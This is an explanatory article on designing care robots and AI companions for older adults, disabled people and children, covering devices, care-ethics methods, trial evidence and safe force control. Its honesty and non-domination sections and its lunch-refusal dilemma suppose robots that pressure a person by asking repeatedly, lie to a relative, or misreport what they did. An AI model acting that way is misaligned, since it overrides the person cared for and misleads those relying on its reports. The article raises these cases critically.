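# Designing care robots and AI companions for homes, eldercare and child care

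## Care robots, companion robots and the people they serve

A care robot helps a person with daily living or health through physical help, reminders or monitoring. A companion robot mainly provides conversation or company. An AI toy is a child's toy that holds open-ended conversations using a language model, an AI system trained on text. Language models produce conversation and, in some robots, plans of action. The categories overlap. A tabletop companion acts as a care robot when it reminds its owner about her tablets, and a humanoid sold for housework will also chat.

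Much of the demand comes from ageing. The World Health Organization expects the number of people aged 60 and over to double to about 2 billion by 2050. The review *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* (2025) cites this figure and the worry that there will be too few younger adults to look after them. The United States already has too few home care aides, which the Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* attributes to low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads. Whether robots can fill much of that gap is an open question. A 2025 review of 41 studies of robots in later life, published in *Geriatric Nursing*, reported benefits for depression and quality of life alongside concerns about usability and safety, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

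Engineers tend to classify these machines by how they help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, distinguish socially assistive robots, which motivate people and keep them company, from assistive robots, which help disabled people move, wash and eat. Teleoperated robots let a clinician or carer visit from a distance. Service robots carry and disinfect things, and "ambient" systems such as pressure mats, radar and wearable sensors monitor people in the background without a robot. Installations often combine several of these. The categories are useful mainly because they differ in the harm they can cause. A machine that only talks can mislead or nag people, while one with an arm can also bruise them and one with legs can fall on them.

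### The machines in late 2026

The simplest design imitates a pet. PARO, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby harp seal, has sensors under its fur and responds to stroking by moving its head and flippers and making seal noises. It cannot speak, cross a room, remind anyone to drink or detect a fall. Even so, when the robotics laboratory of Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, asked focus groups of older adults in memory care units what sort of robot they would like at home, many preferred something like an animal.

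ElliQ is a tabletop robot made by Intuition Robotics, which has a code of ethics for it. It has a swivelling head, rather like a desk lamp, next to a screen. It starts conversations unprompted, gives reminders and places video calls, but it has no arms or wheels. Begum finds tabletop robots neither mobile nor functional enough. She wants to take work off the carer (the relative or paid worker who looks after the person), and that work includes much more than keeping the person company.

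Stretch 4, which the Californian firm Hello Robot launched in May 2026 at nearly $30,000, is a wheeled base with a mast and a telescoping arm. Begum's focus groups said it looked like a coat hanger. Begum's laboratory, with money from the National Institute on Aging, runs one in the New Hampshire apartment of Brian and Brenda Marquis. Brian is 59 and has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him. Several times a day the robot prompts him to exercise, eat lunch, drink water or take his medicine. The usual version can also fetch a water bottle and hold it while someone drinks through a straw, or help with the fine print on a prescription. It cannot lift a person or climb stairs. Brian told the reporter that the robot "just really kind of set me free almost", and Brenda can now go out for groceries. One satisfied household is weak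 evidence that such robots work in general.

Humanoids get more attention but have so far done less for people who need care. The best-known one for private homes is NEO, from the American company 1X. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and wears a knitted suit over a soft body. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night, and that software updates would add more skills. In an early press trial described in Smartmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO took more than a minute to get a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. A person in a virtual-reality headset was controlling all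 of these movements. The first owners' robots will do only basic tasks on their own, and 1X has locked the cooking function.

NEO's hardware is ahead of its software. Its hands can sense touch and control their grip, but the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores (Vargas, 2026, *Home robots can already walk*). It also runs for only four hours on a charge (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). Helping elderly parents or disabled people is an eventual goal that 1X acknowledges it is still refining, according to eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*.

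In late 2026, NEO is most safely described as a robot with many pre-orders that 1X's employees are testing, since none of the accounts below records one arriving at a paying customer's home. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), a statement of 30 April, told buyers that some of them would get their robots that year and others later, and that robots coming off the line were going first to the company's own staff for testing in their homes. Pre-orders had filled a year's production of 10,000 robots in five days, though a pre-order required only a refundable $200 deposit. On 25 October, the headline of *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, declared that humanoids had finally come to people's flats, but the magazine's summary of the story supports only the weaker claim that NEO is on sale and works under an operator's control.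 Smartmania, writing after the factory had opened, still listed the first American deliveries as due before the end of the year.

Its rivals are not obviously closer. On 17 September 2026 the Californian company Figure published results for its humanoid, which it had tested in 30 homes that had contributed nothing to its training. Asked to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed, the robot finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a comparable system without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. The gain is large, but the figures are the company's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed them. Shipment numbers also need careful reading, because most of the robots went to a few specialised uses. Manufacturers shipped almost 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, by the consultancy IDC's count in Exame's *A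 China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026), and 69% of them went to research and education, shows and exhibitions, or government data-collection centres.

AI toys are already in children's bedrooms. Gabbo, a soft toy from the American company Curio, sends what a child says over the internet to a language model and speaks the reply. It can answer almost any question, invent stories and keep talking for as long as the child does. It cannot supervise a child or come to help. Its language model can also give false or unsuitable answers, which is partly why some lawmakers want to ban such toys.

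### How such a machine works

All of these machines run a similar loop. Sensors pick up sound, touch, images or distance. Software uses these signals to estimate what is happening, a rule or a learned model selects a response, and a speaker or a set of motors carries it out. The sensors then register what changed, and the loop repeats. The machines differ in how much of this their designers specified in advance. In the Marquis apartment, Stretch follows a care protocol that is also posted on the wall. It uses its own cameras, along with sensors around the home, to work out where it is and who is in the room, and it gives the prompt to wash only after Brian has entered the bathroom.

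NEO relies much more on machine learning. Two wide-angle cameras and a set of directional microphones feed a computer inside the robot. A language model handles conversation, while a learned controller called Redwood, which 1X trained on real-world data, moves the legs and hands together. The motors pull on tendons. A newer controller, the 1X World Model, first generates a short video of the task being done and then converts it into movements. 1X says this works better in clutter and changing light. It is slow, however, needing twelve seconds of computing for every five seconds of movement according to Smartmania, and the robot still has trouble pouring. When the software cannot manage a task, a remote operator may take over and drive the robot through its cameras and controls.

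A care robot can fail at any step of a task, and a person waiting in an armchair can't tell which step went wrong. If the robot doesn't bring the water they asked for, it may have misheard the request, lost track of who made it, or dropped the bottle in the kitchen.

### Why care differs from other uses

The person cared for (the older adult, disabled person or child whom the robot serves) may be unable to switch off a robot they dislike or send it back, as the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues list poor hearing and sight, cognitive decline and little experience with digital devices among the ordinary conditions of the work. A bump that is harmless to a healthy adult can injure a frail person. A person with dementia may forget what the machine is, or that they agreed to it. A small child cannot judge whether what a friendly voice says is true.

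A relative or an institution often chooses the robot, and the person cared for lives with the result. Brenda Marquis, for example, wrote to the university, at first to ask about robotic dogs, and her husband got the reminders. That turned out well for both of them. When an arrangement like this goes badly, a person who cannot get out of bed cannot leave the room to avoid the robot. Any complaint has to go through the relative who bought it or the staff whose work it saves, and the person has to be able to remember and describe what happened.

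The support and oversight available also depend on where the person lives. Residential care homes have staff on site who can reset a robot, and the homes are subject to care regulation and audits. In a private home, there may be long gaps between visits and hardly any technical help, and the robot is covered mostly by consumer protection law and general privacy and safety law. People in private homes therefore spend the most time alone with a robot and have the least outside oversight of it.

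The people and companies involved with a care robot want different things from it. The person cared for may want help with washing and otherwise to be left alone. Families want reassurance, and in private homes they usually end up doing the setup and repairs. Paid carers want clear, infrequent alerts, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that staff may disable a system that adds to their workload even when it works. The same chapter gives two examples of conflict. Clinicians may ask for detailed monitoring data while residents want strict limits on recording, and staff may welcome automation that saves time while families would rather have human contact. The manufacturer needs sales and sometimes data, since companies like 1X use recordings from real homes to improve their robots. Although the manufacturer is the party furthest removed from the care, its software updates can change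 how the robot behaves.

### Gentle, trustworthy and non-domineering

Nearly every maker calls its robot safe and friendly. Such words are useful for judging a robot only if they refer to things an observer could check.

A gentle robot, in this section, is one that causes no pain, injury or fright. An observer would look for bruises and falls, measure contact forces, and watch for flinching, crying out or backing away. The definition includes fright because it can do harm without visible injury, and because a person with dementia may not recognize the robot from one morning to the next.

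A trustworthy care robot is reliable, honest and loyal to the person it cares for. Reliability is its success rate at a particular task, and how high that rate must be depends on the task. Figure's 56% success rate is impressive for making a stranger's bed, but a robot that delivered 56% of its daily lunch reminders would miss about three a week. An honest robot tells people accurately what happened and what it is. It does not report a tablet as swallowed when it only saw the packet open, or pass as autonomous while a human is controlling it. Loyalty is harder to observe because a loyal robot and a disloyal one behave identically as long as everybody wants the same thing. A tester has to find or stage a case where interests conflict, such as when the maker would profit from a longer conversation but the person would like to go to bed.

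A non-domineering robot lets the person refuse, stop, correct and redirect it without pressure or penalty. One can count the words or steps a refusal takes, time how long the robot takes to stop, and note what happens after a "no". The count has to come from the actual user, since someone who cannot work a phone cannot use a stop button on it. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* describes two arrangements between manual control and full autonomy. In one, the robot suggests an activity and waits for explicit agreement, as Stretch does when it asks Brian Marquis for a yes or no before exercise. In the other, the robot announces what it is doing and carries on unless the user objects. The second spares people a good deal of talking but, according to the review, risks taking over their autonomy. Someone who needs ten seconds to find a word may have no real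 chance to refuse.

The three requirements can conflict, even over a missed meal. Suppose a woman of 84 with early dementia lives alone with a robot her daughter bought. At noon it asks whether she would like lunch, and she says no. At one o'clock it asks again and gets the same answer. She is hard of hearing, so she is most likely to hear the robot if it speaks loudly from close by, but that might frighten her. She also takes a diabetes medicine that can push her blood sugar too low if she skips meals. She has told the robot not to bother her daughter at work. Then the daughter calls and asks it whether her mother has eaten.

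If the robot accepts the mother's refusal to eat, it is non-domineering, but her blood sugar keeps falling. If it asks again every ten minutes, she will probably eat because she has learned that refusing is pointless. Telling her daughter the truth goes against the wishes of the mother, to whom the robot owes its loyalty. A false answer is a lie about her health, and refusing to answer will alarm the daughter anyway. The robot may also be wrong about the facts, since the mother could have eaten a sandwich off camera in the bedroom. A better reply on the phone would solve little of this. When the robot arrived, somebody should have asked the mother what her daughter may know about her meals, and asked whether this robot should have the job of getting a diabetic woman to eat.

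## Choosing which care tasks to give a robot

The first decision in designing a care robot is whether a robot should do the task at all. Designers can decide, for example, not to build a robot that gets a diabetic woman to eat her lunch. A team that already has a machine and is looking for a use for it can easily skip this decision. It is safer to start with the task, work out what a good carer does during it, and only then ask whether a machine could take over all, part or none of it.

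Care tasks usually involve more than their names suggest. A carer who brings the morning tea also notices if last night's cup is still full or the person is short of breath. If a robot only delivers the tea, those observations are lost.

### Care ethics as a design method

*Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) describes the four phases of care identified by the care ethicist Joan Tronto, and the quality each requires of a carer. First, someone notices that a person needs something, which takes attentiveness. Second, someone takes responsibility for meeting the need. Third, someone gives the care, which takes competence, since good intentions are little use if the carer cannot do the job. Finally, the carer finds out how the person has received the help, which takes responsiveness. This matters because the carer may have misread the need, a new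 one may have appeared, and the person receiving care often has less power than the person giving it.

Most of what engineers call a robot's task belongs to the phase of giving care. Sensors can do some of the noticing, and a robot can ask whether its help worked, but it cannot be held responsible for a mistake. *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* therefore leaves responsibility with human carers, designers and institutions. Parviainen and Pirhonen go further, arguing from the importance of touch that robots can take care of elderly patients but cannot care about them. Even a designer who disagrees needs to know which human is responsible for each task before the robot starts doing it.

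In *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, Aimee van Wynsberghe turns Tronto's phases into a method called care-centred value-sensitive design. The name comes from value-sensitive design, a computing approach in which designers treat moral values as product requirements from the start. Her version has five components: the context (a hospital ward, a nursing home, a private home), the practice (lifting, bathing, feeding), the people and equipment involved, the type of robot, and how Tronto's moral qualities appear in what everyone does. Yuan and colleagues explain that she replaces responsiveness with reciprocity to stress that carer and patient respond to each other.

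The method has three steps. First, the team describes the practice as people do it now, including where it involves attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity. Second, it describes the robot and its capabilities. Third, it describes the practice again with the robot added and looks for what has shifted or been lost. In bathing, for example, a carer draws the curtain for privacy, gets the water temperature right, and chats to build the trust she will need later, when the patient has to be honest about symptoms or take medicine. A team that recorded only "wash the patient" would have no reason to notice that an automatic bathing machine had removed this chance to build trust.

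### Lifting someone out of bed

In Tronto's terms, helping a nursing-home resident who cannot get out of bed alone involves four tasks: noticing that he needs to get up, taking on the job, moving him to the wheelchair without hurting him, and checking, once he is seated, whether he is dizzy or in pain. A lifting robot does the third of these tasks.

Van Wynsberghe starts with current practice, which is less flattering to human care than one might expect. Many homes already lift people with a mechanical hoist. The nurse works it by remote control and doesn't touch the patient during the lift. She can't meet his eye either, because he is high in the air and she is watching the remote. Her attention is already split between the patient and the machine. But she is in the room, and she decides whether and when the lift has succeeded, which the hoist cannot do.

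Van Wynsberghe then discusses two Japanese machines. RI-MAN, from the Riken institute, is an autonomous robot that lifts patients. It takes over all the moral qualities of the practice, which no longer includes human touch or conversation. The patient learns to trust the robot, and she asks whether he will still trust the nurse later on. HAL, from the company Cyberdyne, is an exoskeleton that takes weight off the nurse wearing it. The nurse and patient still deal with each other directly, while the nurse and the machine share the competence. Van Wynsberghe judges HAL ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes, and allows that the answer for RI-MAN might be different in a private home. She bases these judgements on descriptions of the machines, without measurements of anyone's trust.

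Van Wynsberghe later complicated this view in *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015), which points out that "lifting" has two legitimate descriptions. It is a way of getting someone from bed to wheelchair at a safe angle, speed and force. It is also a chance for a carer to check a patient's physical and neurological state, make eye contact and build trust. Someone who sees lifting as transport may reasonably prefer a machine to a compassionate helper, while someone who values the company may refuse even a robot that lifts more safely than any nurse. Since neither is mistaken about what lifting is, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would mostly let the patient decide, though they accept that a nursing home cannot comply with every preference.

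They add that residents can choose between a robot and a human only if the human is still available, and this condition is probably the most important part of the argument. If a home buys lifting robots and then cuts the staff who used to lift, residents will get the robot whatever they prefer.

Other tasks are easier to divide between a carer and a robot. Nurses on children's cancer wards collect urine samples to test for chemotherapy toxins, which can pass through the skin, and they often lack time to put on protective clothing. Collecting the sample is unpleasant and does not help the nurse attend to the child. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe a hypothetical robot that drives to the room, waits for a nurse to confirm that she is there, takes the sample from the toilet, and brings it to her so that she can decide what to do next. The robot does the hazardous part of the job, while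 the nurse still looks after the child and remains responsible. Lifting is harder to divide because the carer assesses the patient while she moves him, so a machine that moved him for her would also remove her chance to examine him.

One weakness of the method is that it depends on people foreseeing how a robot will change a routine. Yuan and colleagues note that this is not easy for designers, older adults or carers before they have seen a robot at work. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* also argues that a method aimed only at design cannot fix carers' working conditions. For example, a nurse needs adequate staffing as well as an exoskeleton to have time to talk during a lift.

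### Evidence of benefit

A task can suit a robot in principle and still not be worth giving to one. For companionship, the best test among the studies here is a trial of PARO, the robotic seal. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, recruited 415 residents with dementia, with an average age in the mid-eighties, from 28 Australian care homes. They randomised whole homes so that residents in one group would not come across another group's seal. In nine homes, 138 residents each had individual sessions with PARO for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In ten homes, 140 residents had the same sessions with PARO's robotic features disabled, so that it was in effect a plush toy. The other 137 residents, in nine homes, had their usual care. A research assistant handed over the seal with a scripted introduction, left,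 and came back to collect it.

Coders who watched videos found that residents looked at the working PARO more than at the toy (effect size 0.61) and engaged with it more in speech (0.29). Moyle and colleagues count 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium. PARO did no better than the toy on mood or agitation. Compared with usual care, PARO produced more visible pleasure (0.20) and less agitation (0.12). However, the groups did not differ when the homes' own staff used a questionnaire to rate agitation over the previous two weeks.

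The toy's results for pleasure and agitation fell between those of PARO and usual care, too close to both for the trial to separate them, so the trial does not show that the toy works as well as the robot. The only clear gain from PARO's motors and sensors was in residents' attention. Residents in the usual-care homes had nobody bringing them something soft to hold three times a week, so the visit itself may explain part of the small gain in pleasure.

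*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes an analysis of a ten-week programme with PARO, a robotic seal, in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited most. The researchers recommended keeping PARO for people with low to moderate agitation. However, care home staff may most want to use it with residents whose impairment or agitation is more severe.

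Physical activity is harder to interpret. A later study by Moyle's group, included in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, measured movement with armbands and found a greater reduction in steps with PARO, both day and night. Fewer steps at night could mean better sleep. Fewer steps during the day could mean less restless pacing, but they could also mean that a frail person is getting less exercise.

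Reviews of the PARO literature are more favourable. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO* lists studies reporting more smiling and laughter, better quality of life and lower use of psychotropic medicine. Moyle and colleagues ran their large trial because methodological flaws had made the earlier findings hard to rely on, and its modest results deserve more weight than the number of favourable studies.

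Evidence from private homes is weaker still. Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, found 39 studies in which people used a social robot in a real home. Most involved older adults and expensive, human-like robots that users had rarely helped to develop. Some researchers had recruited only older people who were already good with technology. In four of the randomised trials, it was unclear whether the people assessing the outcomes knew who had received the robot. Two participants took less interest in the robotic pet PARO because, according to their families, they preferred playing with their own dogs.

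The same problem affects ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot that New York State gave to older residents in a pilot without a control group. If participants say they feel less lonely after some months, the robot may have helped them. But they may also have accepted it at a particularly lonely time and recovered somewhat on their own, or the people who disliked it may have stopped answering questions. A comparison group on a waiting list would have addressed much of this problem at little cost.

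### Effects on carers' work

The usual case for care robots is that they make care more efficient and also improve life for the people who receive it. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?* examines this claim for assistive devices and calls it the double-benefit argument. The efficiency claim has held up poorly in places where researchers observed care for an extended time.

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home observing the work before, during and after a trial of three robots, as he recounts in AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*. Hug, a lifting robot, was meant to spare staff from lifting residents by hand. PARO was there partly to distract people with dementia who made repeated demands on staff. Pepper, a humanoid, helped with recreation. All three introductions failed. Staff had to move the robots around, clean and start them, explain them to residents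 repeatedly, watch them in use and put them away afterwards, Wright writes in a 2023 MIT Technology Review article, in a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*. The article also reports some evidence that buyers elsewhere often use care robots briefly and then lock them in a cupboard.

Hug is the most instructive failure because the robot directly addressed back pain, which is very common among carers, yet many staff did not want to use it. They touched and joked with residents a good deal while lifting them, to give both people peace of mind, and Hug got in the way of that. A team that had followed van Wynsberghe's first step and described the existing practice would have had a fair chance of learning this before delivery.

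The robot's software and the year do not seem to be the whole explanation. Ramirez-Nethersole (2026) observed a wheeled robot, Temi, during its first seven weeks in a nursing home near Barcelona in 2023. Temi was supposed to announce mealtimes, liven up the music session, converse, and give the news and weather. The home had chosen thirty of its healthier and more independent residents, which should have made things easier. But the robot needed constant adjustment to get around the dining hall, hold a conversation or schedule a reminder. The roboticists came back to reprogram it only twice, and other people, often a carer, did the rest of the work. Temi was switched off at the back of the room most of the time. Yuan and colleagues, who reviewed 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential care, likewise found that robots burdened carers and could restrict their freedom to care well.

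The Marquis household in New Hampshire had a better experience. Brenda Marquis told the Associated Press, in a story the Los Angeles Times carried, that Stretch had relieved her of hours of daily work. It also saved money on grocery deliveries, which she had been paying for because she was afraid to leave her husband alone for long. The couple had lost their second service dog and could not find enough home care workers. Stretch is a pole on wheels with a googly-eyed screen. Begum, whose focus groups had criticized the robot's looks, concluded that over time "the look doesn't matter". Aaron Edsinger, chief executive of Stretch's maker, thinks the plain design helps, because a humanoid body raises expectations that the robot then has to meet.

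Begum's conclusion is plausible for this household, where the robot does a few specific things that Brian would otherwise forget. Focus groups can only react to how a robot looks, since they haven't lived with it. But appearance may matter more for a robot meant only to provide company, and people who strongly disliked how Stretch looks probably wouldn't volunteer to live with it for months. The conclusion also depends on what people think the robot does. Brenda says she can now go to a mahjong game because the robot will take care of her husband. Stretch can prompt him to exercise and show him a video of how to do it, but it can't pick him up if he falls.

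### The objection about human contact

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, British researchers in robot ethics, have warned that care robots could reduce older people's human contact. Critics also say that companion robots deceive people, but the worry about contact applies just as much to devices that deceive no one, such as a hoist or a bed sensor. For someone who sees few people, talking with the carer who comes to wash them may be the main conversation of the day. *Artificial intelligence for good health*, a review of the ethics literature, records the fear that relatives, friends and paid carers would all come less often, which could increase stress and the likelihood of dementia. In a passage that Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe discuss, Amanda Sharkey refers specifically to people whom robots "predominantly" look after and who lose access to human company as a result. She also grants that robots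 would spare people the rudeness of tired and overworked staff.

Defenders of care robots reply that routine work keeps carers from talking to people. If a machine does the fetching and checking, they argue, the carer can sit down and talk. Some add that a robot gives an isolated person more interaction than they had before. Both sides are predicting how robots will affect staffing and carers' time, and there is some evidence on staffing in nursing homes.

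Economists who used a 2017 survey of about 860 Japanese nursing homes concluded that robots had eased staff shortages without displacing workers or lowering the quality of care, as Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* reports. They estimated the robots' effect using differences in robot subsidies between prefectures. Subsidies make homes more likely to buy robots, so if subsidies affect staffing in no other way, the staffing differences that follow them show the effect of the robots. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would have been misleading, because a rich or well-managed home might both buy robots and keep its staff. Earlier studies summarised in the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots in the service* (2021) had also found some added jobs and less difficulty with staff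 turnover.

The assumption about subsidies may not hold, because a prefecture short of carers might pay for robots and recruitment at the same time. Still, these results count against the simplest version of the Sharkeys' fear, at least in a country that already has too few carers, because a home that cannot fill its vacancies has little reason to dismiss anyone. The result could be different where there are plenty of applicants and budgets are tight.

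The survey also seems to contradict Wright, who watched robots create work, but the difference may be due to the kind of machine. The economists included sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed, as well as transfer aids, mobility robots and social robots. Lee, one of the economists who studied the Japanese homes, writes in a passage quoted by Experience Life that the link between robots and higher staffing is most prominent for monitoring robots. A bed sensor can save a carer from checking every room, and staff don't have to introduce it to residents each afternoon, whereas Hug and Pepper needed a member of staff beside them.

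Staffing levels reveal little about how much contact residents get, though. When a sensor saves a carer an hour, a manager can leave that time for conversation or give each carer two more residents. The defenders' reply works only in the first case, and testing it would mean recording how many minutes a day residents spend with another person before and after the robot arrives. In a private home, the robot may not displace a paid carer. Brian Marquis did not lose an aide to Stretch, because his family could not recruit enough aides. He does have less of his wife's company while she is at mahjong, but she has a life outside the apartment. Few people would object to that, but a family that used the same robot to stop visiting an elderly father would look the same in the sales figures.

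### Accepting, limiting or rejecting a task

A design team can reach a decision about a task in six steps.

1. Watch people do the task without a robot and write it out in parts. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, split the job of escorting a nursing-home resident to therapy into six: receiving the assignment, finding the resident, giving the reminder, leading the way, keeping contact on the walk and handing over to the therapist. They asked residents, staff and relatives to choose the three most important of 14 values for each part.
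2. For each part, note what the carer learns while doing it and what the person gains from doing some of it themselves. Turning on a light is a chore, but Zhong and Schmiedel warn that leaving such things to a robot can gradually erode a resident's autonomy.
3. Ask the person cared for which parts they would rather have a human do. Ask them away from whoever is paying, and ask again once they have lived with the robot.
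4. Name the human who is responsible for the outcome, and check that this person can come when the robot fails.
5. Try the cheapest alternative, such as a plush toy, a bed sensor or a note on the wall. Count all the minutes that each option takes from carers, including charging, cleaning and explaining.
6. Write down what will happen to any time saved.

The team should accept the task if the robot's part can be done separately from the rest, the person wants the robot to do it, and the robot is better than the cheaper option even after counting the extra work it creates. If some parts of the task depend on human attention or judgement, the team should limit the robot to the other parts. It should reject the task if a failure could cause serious harm before the responsible human arrives, or if the robot would stand in for a visit that the person needs but nobody intends to make.

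The woman who refused her lunch would probably get a limited robot, which could tell her that it is noon and bring the sandwich within reach. Someone who can see the plate, talk to her and ring the doctor should judge whether she has eaten enough to take her diabetes medicine safely. If her daughter is at work and no neighbour or paid carer can get there by one o'clock, she needs a lunchtime visitor more than a robot.

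## Making physical contact gentle

Some of the tasks a team accepts will require the robot to touch someone. Washing is a demanding example, because the robot has to keep pressing on wet skin while it moves, and the person may be undressed and unable to get away.

Trained people use very little force when wiping someone's skin. For *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians wear gloves lined with pressure sensors while washing six able-bodied adults, aged 22 to 31, with a wet wipe. Across 128 recordings, mild wiping often gave readings too faint to tell from sensor noise. When a clinician used both hands, most of the high readings came from the hand steadying the person. The volunteers also moved a great deal, partly by choice and partly in response to the wiping. A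 robot that copied the clinicians would need to wipe lightly with one hand while steadying the person more firmly with the other, and it could not assume that the person would stay still.

### From finding the arm to letting go

The robot first has to find the person's body. In the bathing demonstration in *A Study of Perceived Safety for Soft Robotics in Caregiving Tasks* (du Pasquier, Grannen et al., 2025), an overhead camera located the participant's arm on a table, and software planned the path of a towel along it. This was fairly easy because participants had laid their arms on marked spots. Lakshmipathy and colleagues name perception as the main obstacle to washing real people, because no existing method can work out a moving person's posture and body shape fast enough to guide live contact. A robot's estimate of where the skin is may therefore be wrong by centimetres, and the later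 steps have to tolerate that error.

The arm's speed during the approach largely determines how much a mistake will hurt, so the arm should slow down well before the expected contact with skin. The safe way to approach also depends on what the robot is holding. The feeding and cooking system in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) turns a knife blade away from anyone who comes near, which is unnecessary when the gripper is empty.

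A robot should change how it moves when it touches someone. The robot that Wu and colleagues built switches to more yielding control when it passes food into someone's mouth, and it makes an emergency stop if the measured force exceeds a preset limit. To detect contact, a robot needs a force sensor, a touch-sensitive skin, or a way to estimate force from the effort of its motors.

The robot then has to keep the force within bounds while it works. Lakshmipathy and colleagues first had a robot replay a clinician's movements on a mannequin's back without reacting to touch. It pressed much harder than the clinician for most of the run and made the mannequin vibrate. A second version compared the total pressure with the clinician's and moved the hand in or out to match. This removed most of the excess, but if friction curled one of the hand's soft fingers, the hand could no longer reach the target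 pressure and the controller kept pushing it further into the mannequin. They then limited how long the controller could keep trying to reach a pressure it couldn't achieve. They state that the system is not ready for people.

Designers also need to plan how the robot ends contact, because the person may be leaning on it. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid on a wheeled base move beside older adults as they walked, holding its arm or resting on it. Shortly before each stop, the robot warned them and asked them to let go. A robot that cuts its motors when something goes wrong could drop the arm that is holding someone up.

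### Impedance control

A conventional position controller drives a robot arm to the next point on its path and pushes as hard as it must to get there, even if somebody's elbow is in the way. Impedance control replaces this with a rule that ties the push to the size of the error:

F = K(x_d − x) + D(v_d − v)

F is the force the hand applies, x_d and x are its planned and actual positions, and v_d and v are its planned and actual velocities. K is the stiffness, in newtons per metre of position error. The first term makes the arm act like a spring, so the force grows as the hand gets further from its planned position. The second term resists differences between the planned and actual velocities, with a strength set by D, and keeps the hand from bouncing.

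Suppose the camera has misjudged the height of a forearm, so the planned path runs 5 centimetres below the skin. The hand stops at the skin, 0.05 metres short of its target. At a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the robot presses with 200 × 0.05 = 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. At 2,000 newtons per metre, the same error makes it press with 100 newtons, about the force of a ten-kilogram weight resting on the arm.

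The damping term matters when somebody moves suddenly. If the robot's hand is meant to stay still and the person's arm jerks up into it at half a metre per second, a damping of 40 newton-seconds per metre adds 20 newtons of force while the movement lasts.

Making K tiny doesn't solve the problem, because the hand then falls too far behind its planned path. If a wet towel drags on the skin with 4 newtons, a hand with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre trails its path by 2 centimetres. At 20 newtons per metre, it trails by 20 centimetres and misses most of the forearm. One compromise is to keep the arm soft in the direction toward the skin and stiffer in the directions along its surface.

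Mechanical compliance is how far a robot's body or controller gives way when it meets resistance. Impedance control provides compliance through software, so it works only after a sensor has registered the contact and the motors have responded. Soft material gives way immediately, even if the software has crashed. When du Pasquier and colleagues ran a towel along a mannequin's arm, their soft 3D-printed gripper pressed more lightly and evenly than a standard rigid one, though they tested each gripper only three times. Compliance inside the joints may not be enough for comfort. The robot that guided Leven and colleagues' participants has springs in its arm joints, but its arm has hard plastic covers instead of soft tissue like a person's. People who linked arms with it found it uncomfortable and too rigid.

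### Pain-onset limits

The usual ceiling on force is the pain-onset limit, the contact force or pressure at which people begin to report pain, which differs by body region. It comes from factories. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work next to people, requires that accidental contact cause no injury and go no further than the onset of pain. (A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.)

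Many of the original limits came from unverified figures in the literature, so Behrens, Pliske and colleagues measured new ones on 112 people at 28 places on the body for *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022). To test steady pressing, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into the volunteer at about a millimetre per second. The volunteer pressed a switch at the first slight pain, and the probe sprang back. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles in advance.

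He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, turned these measurements into a rule for care robots in September 2026:

F_max = 0.35 × F_pain

For steady pressing on the forearm muscle, they take the pain-onset force as 100 newtons, so a robot may apply at most 0.35 × 100 = 35 newtons, roughly the weight of 3.6 kilograms. The upper arm has the same limit. The limit for the abdomen, where pain begins at 60 newtons, is 21 newtons. In the example of the misjudged forearm above, a force of 10 newtons would be within the limit, but 100 newtons would be nearly three times the limit. If the designers expect position errors of up to 5 centimetres, they can allow a stiffness of 700 newtons per metre over the forearm but only 420 over the abdomen, before counting the force from damping.

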